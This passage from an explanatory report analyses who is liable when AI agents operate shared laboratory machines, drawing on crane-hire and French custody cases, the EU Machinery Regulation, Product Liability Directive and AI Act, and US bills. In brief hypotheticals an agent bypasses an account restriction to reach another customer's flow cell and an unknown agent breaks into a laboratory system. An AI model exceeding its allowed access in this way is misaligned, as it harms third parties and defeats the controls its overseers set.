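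If two organisations keep separate records, comparing them can expose problems that neither would find alone. Suppose the university's file lists 12 requests and the sampler's log lists 24 samples from the same account. Either the university's record is incomplete or someone else has the password. Giving the owner a copy also makes it harder for the deployer to change the record later. But the owner might have its own reasons to hide records. For example, a water authority that forgot to protect its reserve might want to conceal the mistake.

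Owners also need to keep their logs long enough to check a developer's account of what happened. In both of the 2026 cases, more than 80 days passed before the owner heard from the developer. If the Philadelphia police had deleted spam after 60 days, they would have had no record to check Anthropic's account of the tip against.

An agent's full record may contain unpublished research or personal data, so the university might reasonably refuse to share all of it with the water authority. The authority does not need the ecologist's notes to learn which agent emptied its sampler and who had approved it. As a condition of the account, it could require the university to send those details with every command and to preserve the rest of the record for an independent investigator. Since the authority has no agreement with the AI company, it could also insist that the university's own licence oblige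 the company to preserve its records and report any incident to a named person at the authority. These terms would have to be in place before the first sample was taken, since the university would have less reason to accept them once the filters were gone.

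## How the law decides who was in control

Courts were deciding who is responsible for a borrowed machine long before AI agents existed, and they have little newer law to apply to those agents. According to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), few US precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be.

Adding an accident to the crayfish example shows how the older tests would work. Suppose a hospital has sent DNA from a patient's tumour to the commercial laboratory, where staff have loaded it onto a second flow cell. The university's agent selects the wrong flow cell, starts a run and uses up the hospital's only sample. The hospital has a contract with the laboratory but none with the university or the AI company.

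### The hired crane

In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* (1946), a careless crane driver injured a worker at a Liverpool dock. The Harbour Board owned the crane and employed the driver, but had hired both out to a firm of stevedores, who load and unload ships. The hire contract called the driver the stevedores' employee. Under the English rule of vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer was not at fault. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whose employee the driver was when the accident happened.

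The court held the Board liable. The stevedores could tell the driver which cargo to lift and where to put it, but not how to work the controls, and the accident came from how he worked them. The Board also paid him, and only the Board could dismiss him. According to the Lloyd's Law Reports summary of *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith (Liverpool), Ltd* (1945), the regular employer stays responsible unless it proves that the worker had become the hirer's employee for that job.

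An earlier crane case had the opposite result, though again ownership of the crane did not decide it. In *Donovan v Laing, Wharton and Down Construction Syndicate Ltd* (1893), the driver had to work the crane entirely under the borrower's orders. The court asked who had the right to control the act at the moment it was done, and decided that the crane's owners had given up that right.

The roles are harder to match when an AI agent commands a sequencer.

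| Role | Crane | Sequencer |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the machine | Harbour Board | Laboratory |
| Supplies and trains the operator | Harbour Board | AI company |
| Operates the machine | Driver | AI agent |
| Says what work to do | Stevedores | University |
| Suffers the loss | Dock worker | Hospital |

The Board had two roles that now belong to different organisations. If the court asked only who determined how the operator worked, the AI company would be most like the Board, because it trained the model. But the AI company could not have corrected the choice of flow cell that day. The university could have taken the agent off the job, which is the closest equivalent to dismissing a driver.

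A later English case makes it easier to share liability. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker crawled through ducting, broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory. Two firms had the right to control his work, and the Court of Appeal held both liable. A court could take the same approach to the university and the AI company, but only if it accepted that an AI agent can stand in for an employee. Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by the worker, and software has no legal duty to be careful.

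The crane case fits the people in the chain much better. If the agent asks a technician to load a flow cell and the technician drops it, the agent chose what to load, but the laboratory trained the technician and can discipline them. The laboratory would therefore stay liable, as the Board did.

### The French test of use, direction and control

Under a separate rule in French law, whoever has custody of a thing is liable for the damage it does, even if they weren't careless. Until 1941, courts linked custody to ownership. *Jurisprudence. Cbres Réunies, 2 décembre 1941, Franck* (mafr.fr) describes the case that separated the two. Dr. Franck lent his car to his son, who parked it in the street. A thief stole the car, killed someone with it and was never found. The victim's relatives sued the doctor. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, held that he no longer had custody because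 the theft had deprived him of the car's "use, direction and control".

Ownership is now only evidence of custody, so the laboratory would be presumed to be the custodian of its sequencer but could try to show that custody had passed to the university. The university had the use of the machine, and through its agent it set the run time and could stop the run. But the laboratory could also stop the run, and it had chosen which flow cells the university's account could access. French courts usually look for a single custodian, although they can find joint custody when several people hold the same powers.

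The Court of Cassation refined the test in 1956, after oxygen cylinders exploded during a delivery. The carrier held the cylinders but could not examine the inside. The court held that an owner who hands over a thing remains responsible unless the new holder also receives the means to prevent the harm. French lawyers now distinguish custody of a thing's structure, which can stay with its owner or maker, from custody of its behaviour, which goes to whoever is using it. A fire caused by a faulty power supply in the sequencer would be a matter of structure. Starting the wrong flow cell is a matter of how the machine was used, which suggests that the university had custody.

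The AI agent cannot be the custodian because it is not a legal person and so cannot owe compensation. A custodian does not need to understand what it is doing. In 1984 the same court held that a three-year-old, who is a legal person, had custody of a stick that injured another child's eye.

A court could instead treat the AI model as the thing, with the AI company having custody of its structure and the university having custody of its behaviour. It is unclear whether software counts as a "thing" for this purpose. Even if it does, structure and behaviour are hard to separate in a model because training shapes both. An oxygen cylinder with a sound wall can still injure someone by falling on them, but a model's tendency to confuse two flow cells is both a result of how the AI company built it and a way it behaves.

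In the Franck case, the victim's relatives received nothing because the thief was never found. The same could happen with an AI agent that nobody can identify. If an unknown party's agent broke into the laboratory's system and ran the sequencer, the laboratory could argue that it had lost control just as the doctor had, and the hospital might have nobody left to sue. France set up a fund in 1951 to pay the victims of unidentified drivers. Compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI harm is still being discussed. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October considered a version modelled on a US law for nuclear accidents.

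### Employee, agent or tool

Some legal scholars would extend employer liability to AI without making the AI a legal person. Mihailis Diamantis argues in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should be liable for an algorithm, as it would be for an employee, if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. The university meets both conditions, since it set the agent's task and wanted the data. The AI company may meet them too, because it trains the model and earns money from it.

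Others start from agency law, the rules on when one party's acts bind another, as Samir Chopra and Laurence White did in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions. They would apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that the people behind a program could not escape liability by pointing out that the program had no intent to harm.

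The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the main American statement of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as something like an employee. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, explains this rule and argues that it is bad for companies, because an employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting on business of their own, but that defense isn't available for a tool. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal likewise rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer.

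Treating the agent as a tool can also help the university. The user of a tool is often liable only for their own carelessness, while an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under the tool approach, the hospital might have to prove that the university should have tested the agent or restricted its account. If the university had done both and the mistake still happened, the hospital could lose under the tool approach but win under the employee approach. But if the agent had bypassed a restriction to reach the second flow cell, the university could argue under the employee approach that this was outside the agent's job.

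Dickinson Wright also cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a supplier of hiring software had acted as employers' "agent". The alleged agent was the supplier, a company that a court can order to pay, so the case does not show that software itself can be an agent.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, avoids the comparison and would instead trace harm through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring afterwards, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. Like the argument about the untrained dog, this would narrow the responsibility gap by holding people responsible for known kinds of failure. In the hospital's case, the deployment layer stands out because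 someone gave the agent an account that could start any flow cell in the machine. Hilbert's approach is a good way to find careless decisions, but it provides no rule for dividing liability when there were several.

### European rules

#### Is a file of limits a safety component?

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* points out that the regulation covers AI-based safety functions for the first time. The article suggests that anyone who writes a file of device limits for the Model Hardware Standard may have written a regulated safety component.

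A file could count as a safety component under the Regulation, whose definition includes software, depending on what the file does and how it reaches the user. It must be intended to perform a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. Its supplier must place it on the market separately from the machine, and the machine must be able to run without it.

| File of limits | Likely to be a safety component? |
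|---|---|
| A company sells software that caps a robotic arm's speed to protect people nearby | Yes |
| The arm's manufacturer builds the same cap into the arm | Not as a separate product, but it is part of the machine that the manufacturer must make safe |
| A technician enters a cap for the laboratory's own arm | No, because nobody has put it on the market |
| A cap on volume protects a sampler's filter | No, because its failure would not endanger anyone |

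A file that only describes the arm may also fall outside the definition if separate driver software enforces the limits. In that case, the driver would be more likely to meet the definition.

TNW adds that manufacturers in high-risk categories will no longer be able to certify their own products. Those categories include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A fixed list of speeds does not evolve, so a supplier could have a regulated component that no outside body needs to assess. An outside assessment might be needed if an AI agent kept revising the limits from experience.

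The Regulation may not cover every sequencer. Its basic definition of machinery requires at least one moving part, which a liquid handler has but a small nanopore device may not. The Regulation also exempts machines built specially for research and meant for temporary use in a laboratory.

Connecting an agent to an old machine can also create duties. Someone who alters a machine, physically or through software, takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer did not plan for the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain extra protection. A laboratory that let an agent control a robotic arm designed for a trained operator would have to check whether it had made such a change.

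#### Software makers and continuing control

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software, including AI, as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Products put on the market before that date stay under the 1985 rules.

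The new Directive also changes when a manufacturer is considered in control. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The AI company has no control over the sequencer, but it could still be liable for a model update that made the agent confuse flow cells.

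Neither the hospital nor the water authority, which wasted its filters, could recover its losses under the Directive, which compensates only human beings and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. The patient might have a claim if losing the sample led to a second biopsy that caused an infection. They would have to show that the AI was defective and that the defect led to the injury. A court can presume either point if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. It can also presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, which gives companies a reason to keep good logs.

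The Directive leaves claims against a careless deployer to national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some of those claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

#### Providers and deployers

The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers but does not give an injured person a right to damages. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in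 products that other EU safety laws cover.

An agent that chooses when to look for crayfish is probably not high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, so the agent could become high-risk if the water authority used it to decide when to close the town's drinking-water intake. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but a university that licensed a general commercial agent could not easily rely on that exemption.

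Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have duties regardless of how customers use the models. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that these duties depend on computing power and assessments of what a model can do, as well as on where it is deployed. The AI company might therefore have to assess its model for serious risks even if every customer used it for low-risk work, such as studying crayfish.

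### Proposals in the United States

The SAFE AI Act is the most direct American proposal on harm to third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

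If the AI company's model was powerful enough for the bill to cover, this would make the company primarily responsible for the hospital's lost sample, because nobody intended to use that flow cell. The empty sampler is a harder case because the ecologist had asked for frequent samples after rain, and the agent took them. The AI company could argue that the agent did what its user intended.

The draft is not law. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it was signed, so even if the president signed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. States could still adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

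Other bills divide liability between developer and deployer differently. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes one that would hold an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Neither rule would help the hospital if the agent had only made a mistake while using a valid account.

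The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Developers could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed the system without the developer's permission or deliberately misused it. The university did neither, so under this bill, too, the hospital would probably have to sue the AI company. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

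Until Congress legislates, claimants have to use existing law. To prove negligence, according to Keith, they generally need to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury the law recognises, and a link between the failure and the injury. The hospital could argue negligence against the laboratory as well, for giving the university's account access to another customer's flow cell.

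### One named person for the whole study

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 58.33, requires a single person to control each nonclinical laboratory study, such as the animal safety tests that companies submit to the agency. According to the text on FindLaw, each study must have a study director, a suitably qualified "scientist or other professional" who has overall responsibility for the study's technical conduct and is "the single point of study control". The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, as shown on eCFR, uses the same phrase.

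The crayfish survey would not fall under these rules, but a drug company's safety study might well use a sequencer at another company's laboratory. The study's director does not have to operate the sequencer, and directors already rely on technicians, statisticians and outside laboratories. The director has to make sure that everyone follows the approved protocol and, as LegalFix's *§ 58.33* sets out, that staff accurately record and verify all the data, including unexpected responses.

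An AI agent could not be the study director, because it is not a scientist or other professional. A named person would therefore still be responsible, as the rule formally requires, but that person might not control the study. A director who received a weekly summary could be the single point of control on paper while the agent made every important choice. The director would then be in a moral crumple zone, exposed to blame for the agent's decisions.

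The director has to sign every change to the protocol and record the reason, so it matters what counts as a change. In the Oak Ridge experiment, the agent corrected its settings with a formula that the researchers had in place before the run. If a protocol included such a formula, each correction would follow the protocol and need no signature, but an agent that generated the formula during the study would be changing the protocol. The Toronto researcher's mid-campaign change to the injection limit would have needed a signed amendment in a regulated study.

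The rules also require automated systems to identify, at the time of entry, the individual responsible for entering the data. Software could put the director's name on every line an agent writes, but the name would show only who had accepted responsibility for the entry, not whether anyone had looked at it.

The rule can work with an agent if the protocol states which choices the agent may make and the director can follow and stop the work. FDA already expects something similar of clinical investigators in studies on people. Its guidance covers their duty to supervise tasks they delegate to employees or outside parties. The rule would be much harder to apply to an agent that was free to redesign the experiment while it was running, because having the director approve each change first would remove most of the speed that made the agent useful.

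### What contracts can and cannot settle

The parties to a contract can decide in advance who pays whom. The laboratory could require the university to accept every command from its account as its own, whether a person or an agent sent it. The university could agree to pay for any flow cell its agent wasted, and to buy insurance. With these terms, they would not have to argue about whether the agent was more like a worker or a piece of equipment.

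The contract terms would not bind the hospital. Brightmine's *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board Ltd v Coggins and Griffith (Liverpool) Ltd* states the rule from the crane case that terms between the owner and the hirer cannot affect liability to the injured person. The Board had to pay even though its contract called the driver the stevedores' employee.

A contract can move the cost afterwards, though. *Wright v. Tyne Improvement Commissioners and Another* (Sellers, Danckwerts and Baker, 1968) concerned a docker who was hurt in a railway wagon while unloading timber from a hired crane. Whether the hirers had to reimburse the crane's owners was a separate question from the owners' liability to the docker, and it depended on a contract clause about losses connected with the crane's use. In the same way, the laboratory could compensate the hospital and then claim the money from the university.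 If the university could not pay, the laboratory would bear the loss.

AI companies' standard terms shift costs towards the customer. Anthropic's terms make users responsible for everything they submit and for all "Actions" that Claude takes for them. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. According to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, major providers also typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If the university paid $500 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $6,000 under such a cap, however much it had paid the laboratory.

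Those terms limit what the university can claim from the AI company, but a patient with an infection never agreed to them. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly bars a company from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. The AI LEAD Act would make some such terms unenforceable against users as well. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, goes further and would void contracts in which a leading AI developer shifts its liability onto another business.

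A contract also cannot remove a duty to a regulator. A drug company may pay an outside laboratory to run every machine in a safety study, but the study still needs its own director.

Contracts can, however, give outsiders more rights than the law otherwise would. In England, for example, the university and the water authority could agree that riverside residents may enforce a promise to keep six filters for emergencies. A resident could then sue over a broken promise without proving who controlled the sampler.
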